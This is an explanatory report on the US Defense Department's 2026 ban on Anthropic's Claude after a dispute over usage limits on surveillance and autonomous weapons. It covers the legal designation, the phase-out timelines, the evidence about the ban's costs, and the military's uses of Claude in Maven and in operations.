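# The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and what it has cost the department

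## What did the Pentagon ban, and why?

In February and March 2026 the US Department of Defense barred the AI company Anthropic from its contracts and ordered its units and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI language models, in defense work. The department is also called the Pentagon and, under the Trump administration, the Department of War. It acted after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. To impose the ban, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which have reached opposite results. In April 2026 the publication Transformer reported that the department was already suffering from its decision.

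### Claude inside the department

Former leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. The department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the appeals court order that appears in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Claude reached military users partly through Palantir, a defense software company that built the model into tools running on classified networks. These government computer systems hold secret information, and software needs special approval to run on them. Anthropic says it was the first developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to get its models onto those networks. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reported that until shortly before the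 ban, Anthropic supplied the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement known as an "other transaction", which frees an agency from most of the usual procurement rules so that it can buy experimental work quickly. Anthropic agreed to build working prototypes tuned on the department's data and to help officials anticipate how adversaries might use AI. The $200 million was a limit on spending, not a sum the department had already paid or promised.

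Anthropic was formally one of four suppliers on equal terms, but it had no competitor in the classified cloud. The military got Claude both through its own agreement with Anthropic and through software from contractors such as Palantir. Canceling the agreement would have ended only the direct access. A supply-chain risk designation can end both kinds, which partly explains why the department issued one.

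### The red lines and "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic sells Claude under a usage policy that sets rules on what customers may do with it. According to the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited two uses, known here as the red lines: "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

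They rest on rather different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He worried about surveillance that the law does not yet address. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could automatically assemble them into full pictures of a great many people's lives.

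Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because, he argued, current AI models are not reliable enough to power them. He defined these as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection of targets and the attack on them. He allowed that they may prove critical to national defense, and he supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the models more reliable, but by his account the department had not accepted.

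The department's demand dates from 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a memorandum on turning the military into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Hegseth named no company. Officials later spoke of "all lawful purposes", but the demand was still that suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Under this demand, according to Defense One (2026), a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

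In the same memorandum, Hegseth also wrote that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. He wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. That target is useful for judging what the department has lost through the ban.

CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Pentagon officials argued the law already forbids the uses that concerned Anthropic. If that were so, the company would have given up very little by agreeing. Amodei's example of the purchased records shows why he disagreed: the purchase is lawful, so a promise to stay within the law would still allow it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two lawsuits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out both positions at the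 start of her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for these two uses, and the department holds that it, rather than a private company, must judge what its AI tools can safely do.

### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

The January memorandum, issued six days after a US raid on Caracas, opened a renegotiation with Anthropic. Rinehart (2026) argues in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* that the raid had given the company good reason to ask how the military was using its technology. Amodei negotiated for weeks with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the appeals court's chronology, the prohibitions concerning surveillance and autonomous weapons were already in place, and the department asked to change them. Tiron writes that the talks broke down after Anthropic "demanded assurances"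 on these subjects, which makes it sound as though the company had raised a new condition.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term. The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or force the company to lift the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to serve national defense.

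Amodei refused on 26 February. He called the last two threats contradictory because the department was treating Claude as a danger in one and as essential in the other. The argument is partly persuasive, but an official could consider a tool essential and still think it dangerous to rely on while its maker sets the terms. Amodei did not dispute the department's right to pick another contractor, and wrote that if it did, Anthropic would help with the handover and keep its models available for as long as the military needed them.

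The next day, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk in a post on X and gave it six months to hand its services over to another provider, adding "This decision is final" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). He wrote in the post that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (Liang, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

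Trump's order covered civilian agencies as well as the military. Hegseth's extended beyond the government, forbidding anyone doing business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this as a ban on all dealings between defense contractors and the company, including those unrelated to the military. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the department later limited the ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defense contracts and left contractors' civilian work alone.

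The department moved quickly. Hegseth had given his staff 180 days to rewrite its AI contracts, but Rinehart, who considers the department's underlying concerns legitimate, counts only 53 days from the memorandum to the formal designation. The orders came on the eve of the war with Iran, in which the military used Claude. Within hours of the orders, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work.

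### What a supply-chain risk designation is

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government restrict a company or exclude it from defense contracts on the ground that the company creates an opening for spying or sabotage, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains. Contractors also may not build the excluded software into what they deliver to the department. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere without such a designation.

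Lawmakers wrote these rules with hostile states in mind. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) cites federal codes that define the risk as the danger that an adversary could tamper with a system, for instance by planting a harmful function, to spy on it or stop it from working properly. The usual comparison is Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that the first Trump administration restricted. Anthropic's reply to Hegseth, *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), describes the label as "never before publicly applied to an American company". Rinehart omits "publicly" and calls Anthropic the first American company to receive the label, but the qualifier is sensible because a government may keep some exclusions secret.

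Hegseth told Congress that his determination rested partly on a risk analysis and partly on senior personnel's view that Anthropic's restrictions themselves created a danger. He added that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", according to the letter that Tiron obtained.

The department issued two designations, one under Section 3252, a defense procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252), and the other under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both notices arrived together, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its petition to the appeals court in Washington. The dispute produced two sets of rulings because a company must contest a FASCSA designation in that court, while Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California.

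Accounts date the designation to 3, 4 or 5 March, depending on which step they count. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, which is the date on the notice and the one judges tend to use. Anthropic received the notice by email on 4 March, the date Liang gives. On 5 March, the date CBS News counts from, the department announced publicly that it had informed the company, "effective immediately". Anthropic did not receive the determination under FASCSA, with Hegseth's findings, until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

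The letter was much narrower than the post on X. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered the use of Claude only as a direct part of contracts with the department. Contractors could keep using Claude for everything else.

### The phase-out

Six months from Hegseth's post would have ended on 27 August, but the working deadline came from an internal memo of 6 March, signed by the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. CBS News obtained the memo first, and a senior Pentagon official confirmed that it was authentic. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the same memo and also cites the department's confirmation.

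Davies ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, starting with the systems behind critical missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by the same 180-day deadline that they had complied. Davies alone could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work in direct support of national security operations "where no viable alternative exists", and only if the unit submitted a plan to mitigate the risk.

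Breaking Defense obtained a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, which matches the first almost word for word but starts a new 180-day period.

| Order | Period | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

The second memo no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Breaking Defense reports no reason for the change, but the date suggests it was a response to a court ruling. On 26 March Judge Lin had temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation, but delayed the effect of her ruling by seven days, to 2 April. The ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). An order to remove the software that did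 not rely on the designation would be consistent with those terms.

The deadline therefore slipped by about a month, from late August to 29 September. The delay is only weak evidence that removal was going badly, since reissuing the order with the same 180-day limit accounts for all of it. Some parts of the military moved faster than required. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, told its contractors to finish by 1 September to leave time for paperwork.

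### Timeline

- 14 July 2025: The department announces agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept the new term.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses.
- 27 February: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk.
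- 3 to 5 March: Hegseth makes the designation formal, and the department notifies Anthropic and announces it.
- 6 March: Davies orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- 9 March: Anthropic files suit in California and in Washington.
- 26 March: Judge Lin grants a preliminary injunction and finds the official reasons probably pretextual, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports.
- 2 April: Davies's second memo moves the deadline to 29 September.
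- 8 April: The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the FASCSA designation while it hears the case.
- April: Anthropic releases Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, to selected organizations, and Transformer reports on the ban's consequences for the department.
- Late August: Judge Lin rules the designation before her unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.
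- 3 September: A top Pentagon official stands by the ban despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reports Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.
- 25 September: The appeals court upholds the FASCSA designation by two votes to one, the ruling covered in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
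- 29 September: The department-wide deadline for removal expires.
- 5 October: News breaks that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products.
- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.
- 20 November: With that request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably grant it.

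## What did Transformer report in April 2026, and what would prove it?

In April 2026 Transformer, a publication on the politics of advanced AI, reported that the ban was already having consequences for the department. Proving this would take evidence of harm to the department, which is easy to confuse with harm to Anthropic. The evidence would also have to show that the harm had begun by April, when the phase-out still had about five months to run. If users were disappointed with Claude's replacement in August, that would show that the ban harmed the department, but not that it had done so by April.

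### Transformer and its view of the dispute

Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer says its funders have no part in choosing or reviewing its stories. It starts from the view that AI may soon reshape society and could endanger it, and it writes mainly for people who make decisions about the technology. In a job notice of 9 April, Transformer (2026) said it had four people in its newsroom and just over 11,000 subscribers.

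Transformer had already sided with Anthropic before April. Its weekly briefing of 27 February, *The end of voluntary pauses*, called Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon "principled — and admirable". OpenAI claimed that its own Pentagon deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Three days after the briefing, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that this claim appeared "misleading at best".

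Hashim was not simply an advocate for Anthropic, though. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, from about the start of May, he wrote that private companies should not decide on their own how to deploy capabilities like those of Mythos, a view close to the department's complaint about the red lines. Much of the same briefing repeats other outlets' news, including what National Security Agency (NSA) staff thought of Mythos, so a claim that appears in both Transformer and a newspaper may be only one piece of evidence.

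### What counts as a cost of the ban

The department's loss is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if it had kept Claude on Anthropic's terms, with both red lines still in the contract. Nobody can observe the second scenario, and it is easy to misjudge.

Without the ban, the department would still not have relied on Claude alone. It already had agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and a White House draft memo told agencies to use several AI providers, according to press reports that Transformer relayed. The department would therefore have done some of the work of putting rival models on classified networks anyway. The ban added the removal of Claude, the deadline, and whatever the department lost by hurrying during a war.

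The other department would also have had newer versions of Claude. If Anthropic improved the model between February and August 2026, a replacement that only matched the February version by August would still have been worse than what the military would have had without the ban.

On the other hand, the department would have kept depending on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported that defense leaders were shocked by the extent of this reliance and saw the risk of losing access. If Anthropic had restricted or withdrawn Claude in the middle of a conflict, the department would have borne the cost of its dependence then. Moving to other suppliers early insures against that, and the value of this protection has to be subtracted from the cost of the ban. The amount depends on how likely a withdrawal was. Amodei had promised to keep the models available during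 any handover, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

Anthropic's own losses belong in an account of the harm to the department only if they weaken the US AI industry. A newsletter article, *Who Controls Military AI*, reports that more than 100 Anthropic customers expressed concern after the designation and that deals worth $180 million were already collapsing. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) argued on 4 March that alienating a leading American AI company and removing tools already in use could help China.

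### Four kinds of cost

The ban could have created extra work for the department, left it with worse tools, limited its access to newer models, or damaged its suppliers' goodwill. Any of these harms could occur without the others. For example, a unit might spend months replacing Claude but end up with a better model.

| Cost | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor of switching | Staff time, contract money or delayed projects that went into removing Claude, rebuilding tools and getting new approvals | Units that changed models quickly with the staff and budget they had |
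| Weaker tools, during or after the switch | Slower or less accurate work on the same tasks | Equal or better results on the same tasks |
| Lost access to newer models | Units that went without a new Anthropic model when no rival could match it | Continued access despite the ban, or prompt access to an equivalent |
| Damaged relations with suppliers | Companies that refused defense work, left it or asked for tougher terms because of the ban | New agreements on the department's terms |

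Officials have come closest to admitting that the ban burdens the department when discussing the labor it requires. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Breaking Defense treats the six-month phase-out as a tacit admission of how dependent some defense agencies had become on Anthropic. This is plausible, although a government might allow six months to replace any widely used software.

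*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had left Anthropic by 10 September. If the figure is right, the department was able to move most of that work. The figure does not measure how much effort the move took, and a migration that large may have taken a great deal.

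The timing of any trouble with weaker tools matters. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted in early March that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement model made different ones. It said power users would suffer most because they had built the most customized workflows and knew Claude's faults well enough to work around them. Such trouble should fade as people learn the new model's faults. The loss would be lasting if the same analysts were still slower or less accurate at the same task months later.

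Complaints from the first weeks cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, and people complain about most software changes. A side-by-side test on military tasks, ideally run by someone with no stake in the result, would be far better evidence.

The department's defenders can point to how quickly it has adopted a newer model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited an unnamed official who said in August that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini model within four days of its commercial release, far inside the 30-day target in Hegseth's January memorandum. If that speed was typical, the military was not stuck with old models. But quick access to Gemini would not make up for lacking an Anthropic model that could do something Gemini could not, and Mythos is the obvious candidate.

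Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. The department oversees the NSA, so at least one part of the military establishment had the model despite the ban.

Suppliers' conduct is better evidence of damage to the department than their employees' opinions. *Who Controls Military AI* reports that nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to adopt limits similar to Anthropic's, and that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Neither act deprived the department of anything. In late April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", terms OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. Transformer, which covered the deal, also reported that Google had dropped out of a Pentagon prize challenge for autonomous drone swarms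 that same morning. The withdrawal would count as damage if the ban caused it, but Transformer gave no reason for it.

### Who is in a position to know

Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is secret. Claude ran on classified networks, so the people best able to compare it with its successors generally cannot publish what they find. Outsiders cannot check a figure such as the 90%, or even learn whether it measures users, queries or programs.

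The information that does reach the public comes largely from people with a stake in the answer. Officials want the ban to look painless and complete. In a post that Breaking Defense covered in June, Hegseth wrote that the department had kicked Anthropic out "forever" three months earlier. Users of X added a correction calling this "not accurate or truthful", and Breaking Defense agreed, since the orders had allowed six months. The September figure also contradicts Hegseth, because if 90% of the classified workload had left Anthropic by then, about a tenth still remained.

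Anthropic has the opposite interest. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* reported that the company was valued at $380 billion at the time of the orders and was widely expected to be preparing a stock market listing. Such a company may benefit if investors think the military cannot manage without its product. Amodei may well be sincere in his concern, reported by O'Brien and Toropin, that troops might lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations", but he is assessing his own company's product.

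Contractors are not neutral either. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin told O'Brien and Toropin that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor of language models. This explanation is reasonable, because a company that already uses several models can drop one with little disruption. But Lockheed Martin also has good reason not to complain in public about its largest customer, and in the same statement it promised to follow the president's direction.

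Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more weight, and Stanley had little to gain by making the transition sound slow. The account in Ma of the department's dependence looks like a similar admission, but it also helps justify the department's conduct, because the shock of that dependence led to the conflict.

The motives of anonymous sources are harder to judge. Someone who thinks the ban is hurting the military may need anonymity to keep their job, but the official who praised the department's speed with Gemini was also anonymous. A specific detail, such as four days for one model, is more useful than a general claim that all is well or that users are unhappy, because other reporters can try to confirm it.

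Reports also draw on one another, so several articles that agree may all go back to one conversation with one official. On 31 August the defense commentator CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, complained that most accounts of the dispute were second-hand or third-hand, circular or partisan, and that there were few firsthand reports from either side, especially on the details. That is a fair description of much of the evidence on both sides.

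### What the department had felt by April

In April the department had hardly begun to replace Claude where it mattered most. If Stanley's estimate of 17 March was right, forces operating in Iran would not start moving off Anthropic's products until after the middle of April, so a worse replacement could not yet have harmed them.

The department had certainly begun to lose time to preparations for replacing Claude. It was looking for other models and trying to install them, and Davies's first memo gave its contracting officers until 5 April to notify contractors. O'Brien and Toropin reported that some contractors had started cutting ties in the first week of March. Transformer noted on 3 April that the administration had appealed Judge Lin's injunction and had added the heads of several unrelated agencies to the filing. The department and its lawyers would not have spent time on any of this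 if it had kept Claude, but nobody outside can say how much time it took.

The department had also put itself at a disadvantage to the rest of the government. According to The Next Web (2026), as of 15 April Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

Warnings about the quality of the replacements were still forecasts. Brandsit's *How much does AI replacement cost?* says in its headline that the Pentagon "counts losses", but the operators and contractors it cites were warning that a forced move to less efficient tools would endanger the continuity of intelligence work. As daily users, they were well placed to judge and may have been right. The argument in Axios that the ban could help China was also a forecast, and nobody could have tested it within two months.

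Anthropic did not offer Mythos to anyone until April, when it released the model to only a few dozen organizations, according to Transformer. The NSA was reportedly using it by 19 April. Any loss that month from not having Mythos had therefore lasted a few weeks at most, and affected only the parts of the department that had a use for the model and could not get it.

The department's relations with suppliers had visibly worsened by early April, when the open letter and Microsoft's brief were already public. But Google, some of whose employees had signed the letter, accepted the department's terms before the end of the month.

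## What did the military use Claude for, and why was it hard to remove?

The military used Claude mostly to search and summarize large amounts of information, to write software and to help plan operations. Deleting the model was easy, but replacing it took much longer because people had built data connections, instructions and habits around it since late 2024, and any successor needed approval to run on classified networks.

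### Everyday uses

The two sides of the dispute described Claude's work in similar terms. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, mentioned synthesizing documents and making logistics and supply chains more efficient, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Neither man gave examples, and the department has mostly declined to give any. Its leaders may not have known how widely Claude was used. In late February, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) said the department was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. Michael had called Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China, "probably one of the premier users".

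Programmers also used Claude heavily. Several people told Reuters that staff throughout the Pentagon wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Air Force Times, 2026). Staff also used Claude to query large datasets, and developers built agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to sift through data.

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described a more limited role to Scientific American. She said that on classified networks, Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. By her account, it was added to existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Kahn and the developers may have been describing different networks, since the Reuters report does not specify where the agents ran.

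### Claude inside the Maven Smart System

Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune that the department used Claude mainly through Palantir. The best-known product involved is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software that combines intelligence and supports targeting.

Maven existed long before Claude became part of it. The department started Project Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage with computer vision (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew in response to employee protests and Palantir took over. The software now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said commanders had previously consulted "eight or nine systems" for this. Maven also proposes which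 unit should strike a target and with what munitions, and helps assess the damage afterwards.

Palantir began adding Claude in late 2024. By May 2025 more than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven, according to The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*.

Accounts differ on how much of Maven's work Claude did. Two anonymous sources told the Post that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on, because Maven's tools for merging data and assessing damage existed before any large language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it adds that Claude did not recommend targets directly but helped the other components work together, as a sophisticated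 interface for the human operator. Based on conversations with people at Palantir, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) says language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of the company's custom applications.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Post's sources described the combined output of Maven and Claude without saying which of them produced the list of targets. The Post also cites a Georgetown study in which Maven let 20 people in an artillery unit do work that had taken 2,000, but that is evidence of Maven's value and not much evidence of Claude's.

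Claude could still be hard to give up even if it was an add-on. If many of those 20,000 people used it to ask Maven questions and read the answers, removing it would have disrupted their work even though the underlying system kept running.

### The raid on Venezuela

Claims that the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, come from anonymous sources. Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that cited people familiar with the matter, and Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid* cites two sources. Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on whether any particular operation had used Claude.

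Claude's contribution is less clear. Albergotti reported that it appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but he thought it had played "no meaningful role" because the technology was not yet good enough. The reports make it likely that someone used Claude during the operation, but they don't show that the operation depended on it.

A senior official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether Claude was involved in the raid, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic flatly denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with industry partners.

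### The war with Iran

The US attack on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth ordered the phase-out. At first the department would not say whether it was still using Claude, citing operational security. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, said in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He said humans would always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no product.

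Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on 12 March that "our products are integrated with Anthropic", according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). Klare writes that senior officials confirmed that Maven was used to choose targets in Iran. The closest to official confirmation for Claude itself came on 17 March, when Stanley discussed moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, though the mention of Iran is Bloomberg Government's paraphrase and not a direct quotation.

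Anonymous sources went much further. Two told CBS News that the military had used Claude in the opening attack and was still using it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). One of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had cut battle planning from weeks to nearly real time. Another thought commanders were so dependent on the system that the government would use its legal powers to keep Claude if Amodei tried to withdraw it.

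The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which reprinted the opening of the Post's report, says the military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Those strikes also depended on aircraft, missiles and months of human planning, and nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the military would have struck without Claude.

Claude's role in the worst known error of the campaign is also unclear. On 28 February a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. Intelligence maps had failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Defense One argued that Maven let planners choose targets faster than they could check the data, but it didn't identify a mistake by Claude.

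The military's use of Claude in the war is well established, but accounts of Claude's exact role in targeting come from a handful of unnamed people. The fact that it was used matters more for the cost of the ban, because the department had ordered the removal of a tool that its forces were using in combat.

### Why one model cannot simply replace another

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". That is true of the swap itself, but the work before and after it is slow. Language models take in text and return text, so software that sends questions to one can send them to another after a small change.

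Software needs security approval to run on classified networks, and the reviews are slow. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said installing even Microsoft Office takes months. A rival model might also need different computers. A defense official told Defense One that Claude reached classified networks first partly because it was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the department's main cloud program. Google, OpenAI and xAI had built their models mainly around other clouds.

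According to Defense One's sources, operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the model and rework how they share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely.

**Prompts and workflows.** A prompt is a written instruction given to a model, and a workflow is a series of automated tasks, some of which may use prompts. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cited two people who said Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. People refine a prompt by trial and error until one model reliably produces what they want. Another model, even an equally capable one, may interpret the same prompt differently or answer at a different length or in a different format.

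The department would have to test whether the replacement worked as the military expected. A good score on a public benchmark wouldn't be enough, because public benchmarks don't include the military's data and tasks.

Replacing Claude means retraining users, who have to learn where the new model goes wrong. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to defer too much to machines), worried that this risk would rise slightly early in the switch.

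Much of this has to happen in order. Engineers can't test a model on secret data until it has permission to run where the data is, and training analysts on a workflow makes little sense until it is rebuilt.

In Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir*, Stanley recalls that the first attempt to give troops AI, in the early days of Project Maven, failed even though the models could recognize cars and people. The military was still making decisions with whiteboards, slides, paper and email, and the AI didn't fit into that process. "The real issue is workflow", he concluded. Removing a tool is therefore disruptive once an organization has rearranged its work around it, because the work has to be rearranged again.

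### An illustration: one analyst's reports

This example and its numbers are invented. An analyst uses Maven to track air defenses in one region, and 200 field reports arrive every night. The software selects the reports the analyst has clearance to read and sends them to Claude with a prompt that the team has refined for months. The prompt has instructions to list every missile launcher mentioned, with its coordinates and the date someone saw it, and to leave a field blank if the report doesn't give the information. Claude returns a table, which Maven plots on a map. The analyst starts the morning with the map and a one-page summary.

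Now the department orders the team to replace Claude. The team waits for approval to use the new model, then connects it to the reports and checks that it receives only those the analyst may see. When the team runs the old prompt, the new model writes coordinates in a different format, and the map rejects some of them. When a report gives no date for a sighting, the model uses the date of the report, so some launchers that left weeks ago appear on the map as new sightings. The team rewrites the prompt until the table is correct.

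Next the team tests the new model on 500 old reports with known correct answers. It makes 10 errors, the same number Claude made on these reports. Claude's errors were mostly confusions between two similar launchers, which the analyst had learned to look for, so she caught 8 of them. The new model's errors are mostly in the dates, which she isn't used to checking, and she catches only 4. Until she learns what to check, 6 errors reach her commander instead of 2.

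The satellites, radar feeds and map keep working throughout, but for some weeks the analyst is slower, makes more mistakes, or reads all 200 reports herself.

### How long people expected the change to take

Officials knew before the ban that removing Claude would be difficult. In mid-February, one senior Pentagon official said that "it will be an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). A senior administration official told Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because the other companies' models "are just behind" in specialized government uses. Both officials said this while threatening Anthropic, when they had reason to make its product seem easy to replace.

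The estimates that followed are often quoted together, although they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the estimate | Reported by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Unnamed people familiar with the dispute | Defense One | Three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on classified networks; perhaps twelve months or longer to replace the capability |
| 17 March | Cameron Stanley | Bloomberg Government | More than a month to start moving off the products in use in Iran |
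| 19 March | An unnamed contractor | Air Force Times | Months to recertify systems that run on Anthropic's products |
| 19 March | Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security | Air Force Times | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system that replaces an existing one |

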